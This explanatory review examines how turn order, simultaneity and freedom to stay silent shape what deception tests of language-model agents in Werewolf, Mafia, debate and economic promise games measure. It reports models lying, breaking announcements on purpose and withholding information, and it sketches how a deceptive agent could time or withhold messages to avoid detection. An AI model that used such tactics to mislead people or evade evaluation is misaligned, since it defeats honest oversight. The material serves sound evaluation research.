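# How conversation timing and turn structure change what agent deception tests reveal

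## How deception tests decide who speaks and when

An agent deception test is an experiment in which researchers give a language model a reason to mislead somebody and record whether it does. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, sending messages or using tools to pursue a goal. Some tests ask one model a single question. Others put several agents in a conversation and need a turn schedule, a rule for which agent may send a message or act, and when. Most experimenters use fixed turns, whereas agents used in companies can often receive a message at any moment and leave it unanswered. The schedule affects the result because it determines what an agent has read before it responds and whether it must respond at all, so a lie that works at one position in the turn order may be useless or unnecessary at another.

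### Werewolf as a test

Many of these tests are social deduction games, such as Mafia, Werewolf or Among Us, in which a minority with hidden roles must mislead the majority. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Werewolf for eight language models. The program secretly assigns two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers, and only the Werewolves know each other's roles. At night the Werewolves pick a victim, the Doctor picks a player to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. By day a moderator announces any death, and the survivors talk, taking turns for at most two rounds, before voting on whom to exile. The village side wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they equal the remaining players in number. The role itself gives a Werewolf a reason to deceive, because it loses if it answers honestly.

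Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues score models by game results and don't count lies. From about 31,000 games, they estimate how much each model adds to its side's chances of winning in each role, which separates skill as a Werewolf from skill as a Seer. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has each speaker privately label its own statement as honest or deceptive while the other players rate it. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) treats everything a Mafia player says as a lie and measures how often another model, reading the transcript, identifies the Mafia. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose whether to take the deceptive role, and separately reports how often they choose it, how well they hide it and how well they spot it in others. A "deception score" can therefore mean a win rate, a lie rate, a failure of detection or a willingness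 to deceive, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Deception, withholding and collusion

From here on, deception means causing or maintaining a false belief in another party through a false statement, a misleading statement or deliberate withholding. This definition is intentionally broad. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates an influential definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent can deceive without lying, through true statements or strategic omission, but must do so intentionally. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves out intention and defines deception only by whether a system's signals lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Silence fits the survey's definition only if not sending a message counts as a signal.

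Withholding means deliberately not telling others something relevant, and an agent can do it by leaving the information out of a message or by sending no message. Agarwal and colleagues include "omission" among their types of deception, but they label individual statements, so a Werewolf player that stays silent produces nothing to label. Requiring an agent to speak does not ensure that it discloses what it knows. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran a small version of Mafia in which every surviving player sends a message in each of two rounds. In 69.9% of games, the small model Llama 3.1 8B never disclosed its role when playing a detective who knows for certain who the culprit is. This may not have been deliberate, because a weak model may simply fail to recognize that it should disclose its role.

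The labels can be unreliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' table of results by role, Villagers marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, nearly the same share as the Werewolves' 56 of 74, apparently because the models counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The abstract's figure for Werewolves, 31% of turns, is much lower than the table's.

Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of a third party, such as buyers or an overseer. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews several definitions, including a common one that also requires a secret agreement and an intention to work together. The paper's own definition depends mainly on harm. At least one outsider must end up strictly worse off, or the agents are only coordinating or cooperating. For example, two Werewolves who vouch for each other are colluding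 against the village, but two agents that divide a programming task between them are not colluding.

Whichever of these a test measures, the result depends on both the agent and the setting. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six economic games of ten rounds each. In every round, an agent privately wrote down a plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The researchers counted how often the act differed from the announcement. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player bears a cost. Across the games, GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. The agents announced in a fixed order in all six games, so these differences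 came from the payoffs rather than the timing. Not every broken announcement was harmful. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents kept announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left all of them better off than if they had ordered what they announced.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The village side won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 56.7% under the final, balanced ones. The rule changes covered speaking order, voting order, the handling of ties and the Doctor's powers. The largest drop, from 72.4% to 60.6%, came when speaking order, voting order and tie-breaking changed at once. Rules can therefore change the win rate considerably even when the model stays the same, but the experiment can't show how much of the change came from speaking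 order.

### Turn schedules, from rigid to free

Most of the tests in the literature use one of six schedules. The schedules differ in what an agent knows when it speaks and whether it can decline to speak.

| Turn schedule | What the agent knows when it speaks | Can it decline to speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The prompt, with no live partner to react to | No, but it can refuse or evade |
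| Round-robin | All earlier messages, and who is still to come | Usually not |
| Random order | All earlier messages, but not its place in the next round | Usually not |
| Simultaneous messages | Messages from earlier rounds, none from the current one | Depends on the test |
| Bidding for turns | All messages up to the current bid | Mostly, by bidding low |
| Free timing in a live chat | All messages that had arrived when it began to write | Yes |

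*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a single-prompt test. The model first answers a prompt that pressures it to lie. To find out what the model believes, the experimenters then ask about the same fact three times without pressure. They count a lie when the pressured answer contradicts that belief. They put evasive answers in a separate category, which is the closest this design comes to recording silence. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes an even narrower test, in which the experimenters write the agent's public promise and check only whether the agent keeps it, to separate willingness to break a promise from skill in making one.

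Round-robin, in which every agent speaks once per round in a set order, remains common in 2026. Shi and colleagues use it for announcements. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use it for debates, but they rotate the first speaker each day and allow agents to forfeit a turn. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), nine Werewolf players speak in sequence. In the Among Us games in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents also act one after another, and when one reports a body, every survivor can speak up to a set number of times before the vote.

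Costa and Vicente randomize the speaking order instead. Their game begins with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. One villager dies on the first night, and the three survivors send one message each per round, then vote without seeing each other's votes. By chance, the mafioso may have to speak first, before anyone has accused it, or may speak last, after seeing the detective's whole case.

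When agents send messages simultaneously, none of them can fit a story to what the others are saying in the same round, and two liars cannot check that their stories agree. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) uses such rounds in its test of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances among European powers. Each agent reads the previous round's messages and then decides which powers to write to, so it can court some and stay silent towards others. But *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts each of two agents to send one sentence of about eight or nine words per round before they choose their actions, and gives them no option to send nothing.

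Bidding comes from *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), where agents state how much they want to speak on a scale from 0 (only listening) to 4 (having to respond to a direct address). The highest bidder speaks. An agent that bids 0 may still have to speak, because if every agent bids 0, the tie-break gives one of them the turn. *Even More Deception* (2026) describes a Werewolf study that uses the same scale.

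Free timing removes turns altogether. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built a live Mafia chat in which one agent plays with a group of people and repeatedly decides whether to wait or send a message. However, messages that arrive while the agent is composing do not change what it is about to post. Kao and colleagues adapted the design for games played only by agents. They object to fixed, random and bid-based speaking orders because human players follow no such rule, which makes agents hard to compare with people.

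### One accusation under two schedules

In the following hypothetical exchange, three agents are playing a game like Werewolf. One of them, the suspect, is the Werewolf. The accuser has only a hunch. The witness saw the suspect outside the victim's house at midnight, but the suspect does not know that. A vote follows the discussion.

Under round-robin, each agent sends one message, in the order accuser, suspect, witness. The accuser names the suspect, which must answer before it learns that a witness exists. A bare denial would sound weak, so the suspect adds that it was at home all night. The witness then contradicts this, and the suspect cannot revise its story before the vote. The transcript now contains a clear, checkable lie. The speaking order contributed a lot to this, because the suspect would have had no use for that lie if the witness had spoken first.

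Under free timing, the accuser says the same thing and the suspect waits. If the witness comes forward, the suspect can admit that it was outside and invent an innocent reason, which is a better lie because it fits everything the others know. If the witness hesitates, perhaps for fear of being the next victim, the suspect may not need to lie. It can leave the accusation unanswered, and the others will vote with no evidence for the accuser's hunch. A researcher who counts false statements will then find none, although the suspect has kept up a false belief by withholding what it knows. Waiting is also risky, because the others may wonder why the suspect does not answer. Free timing also lets the suspect post first and accuse the witness, so that the witness's later testimony looks like revenge. The fixed order ruled that out because the accuser spoke first.

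### Agents at work, and the missing asynchrony

Deployed agents are closer to the live chat than to the round table. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of Claude Code, its programming agent, that lets an agent in one session message an agent in another, on its own initiative if it sees a need. A busy recipient reads the message between tool calls, in the middle of its task. If the recipient is idle, the message starts a new turn. Depending on its settings, the receiving session may also hold the message back or drop it. The message contains only text, without the sender's conversation history or files, so it does not reveal what the sender left out.

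Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* covers a related feature, experimental and off by default, in which several agents work in parallel, each with its own context, and leave messages in one another's mailboxes without going through the lead agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* covers conversations that also include people. It recommends making new communication channels public within an organisation by default, so that agents have the context they need, and keeping direct messages to Claude for sensitive matters. None of these arrangements sets who speaks next, so an agent that wants to mislead a colleague cannot count on its message being read immediately, and an agent with something to hide may never face a direct question that it has to answer.

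In asynchronous arrangements like these, agents may send messages or act at any time, and events continue while an agent is thinking. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that most multi-agent systems built on language models are not asynchronous. Computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s, traditionally treating agents as independent processes that run at the same time, with no assumption about when a task starts or ends. A basic problem in such systems is that an agent may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch, and the field has standard remedies, such as storing the data or telling the sender to try later. Most language-model agents never face this problem because they run one after another in a pipeline, or side by side as parallel calls.

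La Malfa and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 and found 22 works that model or discuss asynchronous interaction. For scale, they mention a list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents, but only as a reference, so the two numbers don't make a proper percentage. The count of 22 may be too high, because it includes the Diplomacy agent of Bakhtin and colleagues and the simulated town of Park and colleagues, both of which Eckhaus and colleagues cite as examples of predefined turns. It also includes a Werewolf study by Xu and colleagues, part of a line of work that Kao and colleagues class as turn-based. Even AutoGen, a widely used Microsoft framework that allows asynchronous calls, requires developers to define them for each action and event, which La Malfa and colleagues think invites bugs. They want asynchronous calls to be the default and sequential calls the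 exception.

La Malfa and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that a central program directing the agents through a planned workflow is enough for complex interactions. The large companies' frameworks are largely built on that idea. It may well be right for getting a task done, but it is a weaker defence of a deception test, which is meant to predict what an agent will do when no program is calling on it. Experimenters still have a reason to keep fixed turns. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose round-robin to ensure equal participation, and equal turns give every model a similar number of chances to lie. La Malfa and colleagues write about multi-agent systems in general and do not measure how asynchrony affects deception.

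## Speaking first or last

An agent that speaks late in a conversation knows more and can fit its message to what the others have said, while one that speaks early has more influence because everyone after it responds to its message. A liar therefore faces a tradeoff between speaking late, which makes it easier to tell a story that fits the known evidence, and speaking early, which lets it choose whom the group suspects. Both effects can appear wherever agents speak in sequence, including the announcements in Shi and colleagues' economic games.

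*CalBench* (2026) shows that agents can reveal more private information when they speak first, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Agents negotiate meeting times in sequence, and the benchmark scores both the resulting schedule and how much private information each agent reveals. First speakers scored 4.71 for excess privacy loss, and later speakers 3.78. Their schedules were about equally good, with excess costs of 1.84 and 1.86. The first speaker has to propose times, or rule them out, before it can see how much the others are willing to reveal. In a test of withholding, the same agent could therefore look more open when it speaks first than when it speaks third.

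### The last word in Mini-Mafia

Costa and Vicente designed Mini-Mafia, their four-player version of Mafia, so that each game depends on a single exchange. The detective always investigates the mafioso on the first night and so knows who is guilty by day, while the surviving villager knows neither of the other players' roles. The mafioso knows its own role but not which of the others is the detective. The players exchange two rounds of messages, each at most 200 characters long, and then vote. The town wins if the mafioso is voted out, and the program breaks ties at random. Since the mafioso and the detective usually vote against each other, the villager's vote tends to decide the game.

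Each role therefore depends mainly on one skill. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to disclose what it knows, and the villager has to work out whom to believe. Costa and Vicente give every model a score for each skill (m for deception, d for disclosure and v for detection) and predict p, the mafia's chance of winning, with one formula:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at even odds, positive above them and negative below. The formula is the simplest that satisfies three assumptions: only the difference between m and d matters, the villager votes at random if m and d are equal, and the villager also votes at random if v is zero. The formula is an approximation that should work best when m and d are close.

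If the mafioso's score exceeds the detective's by 1, the mafia wins 73% of games when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2. So a villager with a higher v does worse whenever the mafioso is more convincing than the detective. v measures how strongly the villager responds to the better performance, honest or not, although Costa and Vicente call it detection.

Costa and Vicente tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran 140 of the 1,000 possible ways to assign the models to the three roles, always with one model in at least two roles. They ran 100 games for each combination, or 14,000 in total. They then fitted the formula to four fifths of the combinations at a time and predicted the win rates in the rest. The squared error was 76.6% lower than if they had always guessed 50%.

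Because the speaking order was random, the same games can be used to measure the effect of speaking last. The mafioso won 41.45% of the games in which it spoke last, against 35.41% overall. The detective gained slightly more, winning 71.69% when it spoke last against 64.59% overall, a difference of 7.10 percentage points. Speaking last did not help the villager. These comparisons understate the effect because the overall rates include the games in which the player spoke last. The mafia won 41.45% of games when the mafioso spoke last and 28.31% when the detective did, a difference of 13 percentage points.

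The advantage of speaking last probably comes more from going unanswered than from knowing more. The best detectives reveal their finding immediately (GPT-5 Mini did so in the first round in 99.8% of games), and mafiosos almost always respond by accusing the detective. Little is left to learn by the end of the second round, but the last speaker can make an accusation that nobody gets to rebut before the vote. Speaking last is different from disclosing late, which can backfire. In one game from a longer, eight-round version, a detective held back its finding until the others challenged it, and they treated the claim as made up and arrested the detective.

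On the logit scale, the mafioso's win rate rises from −0.60 to −0.35 when it speaks last, a gain of about 0.26 before rounding. This is about a quarter of the gap between the worst and best deceivers among the models Costa and Vicente tested. Against five fixed pairs of opponents, the models' average win rates as mafioso ranged from 19.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 39.8% for DeepSeek V3.1, a gap of about 1.0 logit.

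Among the better deceivers, speaking last matters more than the choice of model. DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini are all within 0.19 logits of each other. If a fixed order had always let one of these four speak last, that model could have ranked first for that reason alone. The comparison is rough because it uses raw win rates instead of the fitted scores, and a logit equals one unit of m only when the villager's v is 1. It also covers only whether deception succeeds, and Costa and Vicente don't report whether mafiosos lie more often when they speak last.

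### Suspicion that depends on position

Liars don't always do better when they speak late. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) ran 60 ten-player games with an added Jester, who wins by being voted out. After every statement, the other players rated how suspicious it seemed from 0 to 1. Werewolves' statements averaged 0.70 in the first third of a day's discussion and 0.83 in the last third, and the Jester's rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Villagers' ratings did not rise (0.27 and 0.25).

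Mittal suggests that listeners hold late speakers to a higher standard because those speakers have had the most time to refine their cover. A simpler possibility is that suspicion causes the late messages. Agents in these games bid for turns, and an accused Werewolf has a strong reason to bid high and defend itself. Mini-Mafia avoids this problem by using a random speaking order.

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) shows that models can suspect a player only because of its place in the speaking order. In its game, SpyGame, four players each describe a secret word, then vote on which of them is the spy, who has a slightly different word. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers had every agent output only a row of dots. An unbiased vote would give each player 25% of the votes, but the first speaker received 32.47%, the second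 27.60%, the third 20.31% and the fourth 19.62%.

The order of names on the ballot mattered even more. Voters picked the first name 43.40% of the time, the second 6.60% and the third 50.00%. The researchers randomized both orders in their main experiments. The figures show how a spy in the fourth seat could have passed for a skilled deceiver without saying anything, but they are mainly of historical interest because the models were weak by current standards.

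### The first word in debates

Experiments on multi-agent debate suggest the opposite. Here, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, which is supposed to make the group more accurate than its members. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten such pairings on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each pairing debated every question twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

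To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model the questions on its own. They then looked at the cases, about 45% of the total, in which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the group chose one of their two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.78% to 66.43%. In both orders, the group was more accurate than the strong model alone, which scored 62.32%.

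Part of this "first-speaker bias" may be pressure from a majority. When the strong model speaks last, it has just read two messages from copies of the same weak model, which will often agree with each other. Xu and colleagues tested the strong model first and last, but never between the two weak agents, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from speaking late and how much from being outnumbered.

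The last speaker seems to give in too easily. When the strong model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. Telling it to be more agreeable cut its influence by 11.07 points. The penalty for speaking last was smaller when the strong model was much more capable than the weak one.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) helps explain why an early answer is so hard to dislodge. Across six settings, debaters ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Instructing one debater to disagree produced more open disagreement but few changes of position. If agents rarely abandon an answer they have given, the best time to influence them is before they answer, and only the first speaker can address the group before anyone else has answered. In Xu and colleagues' debates, only the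 first agent writes an answer without having read another.

In *Group discussion and first advocacy effects*, Weisband (1992) studied the same question in human groups, examining the effect of being the first to argue for a position when groups met face to face and when they communicated by computer. Xu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that who speaks first often affects a team's decision more than who is best informed. They compare their strong model to a senior colleague who cannot undo what a junior one said at the start. The comparison is suggestive, but a junior colleague and a weak model may influence a decision for different reasons.

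Xu and colleagues measured agents' influence over the group's answer in debates where no agent had a reason to deceive. An agent that wanted to plant a false answer would presumably benefit from speaking first too, but they did not test this.

### Human judges of a debate

In another kind of debate, which comes closer to deception, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks a winner, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated such debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They alternated for six turns, giving their version of the facts, then their arguments, then their rebuttals. Neither was allowed to invent evidence, so the debater with the false answer had to mislead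 through its choice and interpretation of the facts. The judges were 369 people who had not read the original story, and each judged one debate.

The study mainly examined rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and needless length, which shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them. Speaking order made a bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without tricks, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75% and 32%.

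The study's design considerably weakens this evidence for an advantage in speaking first. The truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Liu and colleagues regard this as balanced, and it does prevent one side from always having the better position, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% for the stories in which the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% for the others. With only two stories in each order, the gap could have arisen because the second pair was harder. Running every story in both orders would have distinguished between these explanations.

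Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge the same 68 debates to screen the material, but did not analyse those verdicts by speaking order. By that count, the models were right 43% of the time when the truth came first and 63% when it came second, the reverse of the human result. The four debates without tricks lean the same way, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct when the truth came first and 8 of 12 when it came second. So the stories that people found harder were not harder for the models.

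People may favour the side they hear first while models favour the side they read last, or the two groups may just find different stories difficult. The first explanation fits an older finding in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) that GPT-3.5, as a judge, favoured whichever side spoke last.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and none varies one factor while holding the others fixed. We can still ask which differences could explain the conflict.

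The number of rounds explains little about whether the first or last speaker has the advantage. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In the early rounds, all three agents took positions further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it no longer mattered whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. This suggests that more rounds weaken the advantage of speaking first, but that advantage survived four rounds in Xu and colleagues' debates, while Mini-Mafia, with only two rounds, favoured the last speaker.

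The type of listener can't be the whole explanation either, because the results of Mini-Mafia and of Xu and colleagues' debates conflict even though the listeners in both are all models. It might still explain the difference between Liu and colleagues' human and model judges, but people don't consistently favour the first speaker. Costa and Vicente cite psychological research on persuasion, including a 1959 study by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell that linked whether the first or last speech had the advantage to when the speeches were given and when their effect was measured. In Mini-Mafia, the vote comes immediately after the last message.

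A more promising difference is whether the speakers can persuade each other. Mini-Mafia and the debates run by Xu and colleagues both end in a vote, but the debaters all want the right answer and mostly agree by the end. An early message can change both what the others say and how they vote. In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso and the detective will never persuade each other, so an opening statement can persuade only the villager, who reads both sides before voting.

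*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) supports this account. According to Xu and colleagues, the researchers took viewpoints that agents had written independently, changed only their order in the prompt, and found that later viewpoints had more influence. Models may therefore generally give extra weight to what they read last, while in a live debate the first speaker gains a larger advantage by shaping the later messages.

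| Setting | Who decides | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mafia | Usually one uncommitted model | Last speaker |
| SpyGame with empty messages | The players, all models | Later speakers, who draw fewer votes |
| Live debate (Xu and colleagues) | The debaters, all models | First speaker |
| Prewritten viewpoints in a prompt | The debaters, all models | Later viewpoints |
| Detective debates, human judges | One outside person | First speaker, unless the stories explain it |
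| Detective debates, model judges | One outside model | Last speaker, unless the stories explain it |

If this is right, the best position for a deceptive agent depends on its audience. Speaking last should work better against a committed opponent when an undecided model is about to vote, while speaking first should work better in a group of cooperative agents that are still forming their opinions. A test that always uses one order will then overstate some agents' ability to deceive and understate others'. The human judges are the main exception, but the evidence about them is the weakest.

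### Committing before speaking

Another approach is to have all agents disclose their messages simultaneously within each round. The standard illustration comes from the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who asked in the early 1980s how two people who distrust each other could toss a coin by telephone. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the numbers match, while Bob wins if they differ. If Alice says her number first, Bob can always win by choosing the other one. Alice has the same advantage if Bob goes first.

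The solution is to commit first and reveal later:

1. Alice chooses her number, adds a long random string and computes a hash of the two. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text, but from which nobody can feasibly recover the text.
2. She sends Bob only the hash. The random string stops him from trying both numbers to see which one fits.
3. Bob announces his number.
4. Alice reveals her number and the string. Bob computes the hash himself and checks that it matches.

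Bob can't learn Alice's number before he chooses, and Alice can't change it afterwards, because she would need a different text with the same hash. (Blum's own version relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.) The remaining weakness is that Alice learns the result before Bob does, so she can hang up instead of revealing a losing number. They need a rule for that, such as that whoever hangs up loses.

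Experimenters who control the channel can get the same result without cryptography. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, the program asks one agent for its message and stores it where the other cannot see it. It then asks the second agent, which has read only the earlier rounds, and shows each agent the other's message once both are finished. The agents also choose their actions without seeing each other's choices. The calls run one after another, but neither agent gains information from going second. Hashes become useful when the agents belong to different organizations and no neutral program relays their messages.

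If the suspect and the witness in the hypothetical game each had to commit to an account of the night without first reading the other's, the suspect could not adjust its story to the testimony or influence the witness's account by speaking first. Two liars could still use a story they had agreed on beforehand.

A commitment shows that an agent settled on a statement in advance, but not whether the statement is true. An agent can also commit to something vague enough to fit any testimony. Once the messages appear, readers still have to read them in some order, so a bias like the one in SpyGame can persist even though nobody spoke first. From the next round on, every agent has read what the others said and can adapt to it.

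The more basic difficulty is that free conversation consists largely of replies. A detective who asks a suspect where it was at midnight needs an answer written after the question, and cross-examination is useful mostly because of follow-up questions that nobody could have prepared. Commit-then-reveal therefore suits statements that each agent can decide on independently, such as alibis, votes, bids and opening claims. Applying it to the questioning that follows would stop the agents from responding to each other.

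## Having to speak or being free to stay silent

Speaking order matters only when agents have to speak. An agent that may stay silent can sometimes deceive without lying, by keeping what it knows to itself and leaving the others with a false belief. Experiments by Jerick Shi, Vincent Conitzer, Zhijing Jin and colleagues are the most direct evidence that a test's protocol shapes the deception it finds. In some of the experiments, every agent had to announce what it would do, and agents that planned to deceive planned false announcements. In another, agents could choose to send nothing, and most of the deception they planned consisted of withholding information. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, presents the experiments together and concludes that a deception rate describes a model, a protocol and a set of goals jointly.

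### Promises the agents did not write

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports the simplest of the experiments, in which the researchers wrote the promises themselves. Nine models faced six economic games, each played once. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. In a group of five, everyone gains $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one, but an agent that orders the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one gains $6.80. The researchers told the model that it had publicly announced one of the dishes, told it what the other, fictitious diners had announced, and asked what it would actually order.

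The models broke 56.6% of these promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When they could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, they broke it 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense.

GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale of awareness. Most models usually didn't mention the announcement in their reasoning, or mentioned it without acknowledging any change. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly picking the best payoff without reflecting on the promise. That seems right, although the prompt called only for "brief reasoning", so a model may have noticed the conflict without writing it down.

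It is hard to call this deception, because the model didn't choose the promise, nobody relied on it, and the instructions were to maximize its payout. The researchers assigned the promises so that every model would face the same choices, but this also left the models with no false statement to plan.

### A compulsory announcement

In the repeated games, Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements. At the start of each round, each agent privately planned what action to take, what to say in public and how to react to the others. On its turn to announce, an agent could not pass and had to name a specific action. It chose what to do only after reading all five announcements.

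The private plan lets the researchers separate two ways of breaking an announcement. If an agent plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and orders the expensive one, the deception is premeditated. If it plans and announces the cheap dish but then orders the expensive one, it is impulsive. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already contradicted the plan:

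premeditation rate = broken announcements that contradicted the plan / all broken announcements

In the Diner's Dilemma, this premeditation rate was 99.9% for GPT-5.2, 99.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 98.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 and Llama broke nearly all their announcements in that game, so 96.6% of GPT-5.2's turns and 98.2% of Llama's were premeditated deception. In Public Goods, where agents decide how much to pay into a shared pool, all three models had premeditation rates above 90%.

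Premeditation was less common than the summary of these results suggests. Shi and colleagues put it above 96% for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, a game about visiting a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go, but their table implies 32.3%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model meant to volunteer when it said so, but changed its mind after reading later announcements that others would volunteer too. If so, its original announcement was not a lie.

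The protocol probably encouraged the planning. An agent that must say something about its order can either admit that it will take the expensive dish or lie about it. The prompt also asks about the action and the announcement separately, which suggests that the two may differ. The program then showed the agent its plan again when it announced and when it acted, which may have made the agent more likely to follow the plan. Shi accepts much of this, writing that when a protocol provides a stage for planning deception, "agents use it".

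### Speaking last in the promise games

Shi and colleagues also tested speaking order in the repeated games. They put one agent running a different model among four that shared a model, and had it announce either first or last. Pairings of three models across six games gave 36 comparisons. The odd agent earned more by speaking last in 17 of them, less in 18 and the same in one. It lied about equally often in both positions, breaking an average of 48.9% of its announcements when it spoke first and 49.1% when it spoke last.

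Position seemed to matter more within some games. In Tragedy of the Commons, where a lake collapses if the group overfishes, the odd agent broke more announcements in last position in five of the six pairings. In Weakest Link, it broke fewer in that position in five of the six. With only 20 repetitions per setup and this many comparisons, some such patterns will arise by chance.

These results are compatible with those from Mini-Mafia, where the last speaker made an accusation that nobody could answer before the vote. In the promise games, every agent reads all the announcements before acting, so speaking last helps an agent choose what to announce but not how to act.

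For the same reason, one of the researchers' explanations looks incomplete. A Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round in the Diner's Dilemma when it spoke first and 0.23 when it spoke last. The researchers suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so hearing more of them makes Llama easier to exploit. But in both cases, Llama had read every announcement before it ordered.

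### A settlement where agents can say nothing

Shi then dropped the compulsory announcement. In a simulation, four agents running GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting each scout one region around a settlement. The settlement uses one unit of food and one of water per round and dies if either runs out. Each agent sees only its own region, where supplies, droughts, storms or bandits may appear, so it often knows things the others don't.

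Each agent starts each of the ten rounds by making a private plan. It can then send one public message and one private message, or write "NONE" in place of either. A message reports on a region or promises an action. After reading the messages, the agents move, gather supplies, deposit them in the settlement or stay put. They can choose whether to speak in each round, but not when during the round they speak.

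Every agent also has a private goal. An aligned agent has to ensure the settlement survives, and a competitive agent has to end with the most food, water and gold. Shi ran 50 games with four aligned agents, 50 with four competitive agents, and 50 with two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that had to visit every region. The 150 games contain 6,000 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent's turn in one round.

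Fixed rules checked each report against what the agent sending it had personally seen. A report counted as deceptive if it described something the agent had not observed, denied that anything had happened when something had, or was vague about large quantities. The rules set aside reports they could not check. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, then compared each agent's plan with the labels on its messages. It marked a round as premeditated if the plan contained the same type of deception as the behaviour, and as impulsive if the agent deceived without such a plan. A round also counted as premeditated if the agent planned to withhold something and then sent no message.

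| Goals | Messages per agent per round | Per-message rate | Per-opportunity rate | Premeditated rounds | Impulsive rounds | Premeditated rounds with no deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | 0.86 | 28.65% | 23.25% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 19.31% | 14.20% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 85.2% |
| All competitive | 0.41 | 21.65% | 7.95% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 92.9% |

The aligned agents sent the most deceptive messages but rarely planned them. In one of Shi's examples, from the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, an aligned agent in a forest with one unit of food and no water reported finding three units of water. It did so in the opening round, before anyone had sent it a message, and had nothing to gain. This looks more like a model making things up than an attempt to mislead, so it counts as deception only under a definition that leaves out intention.

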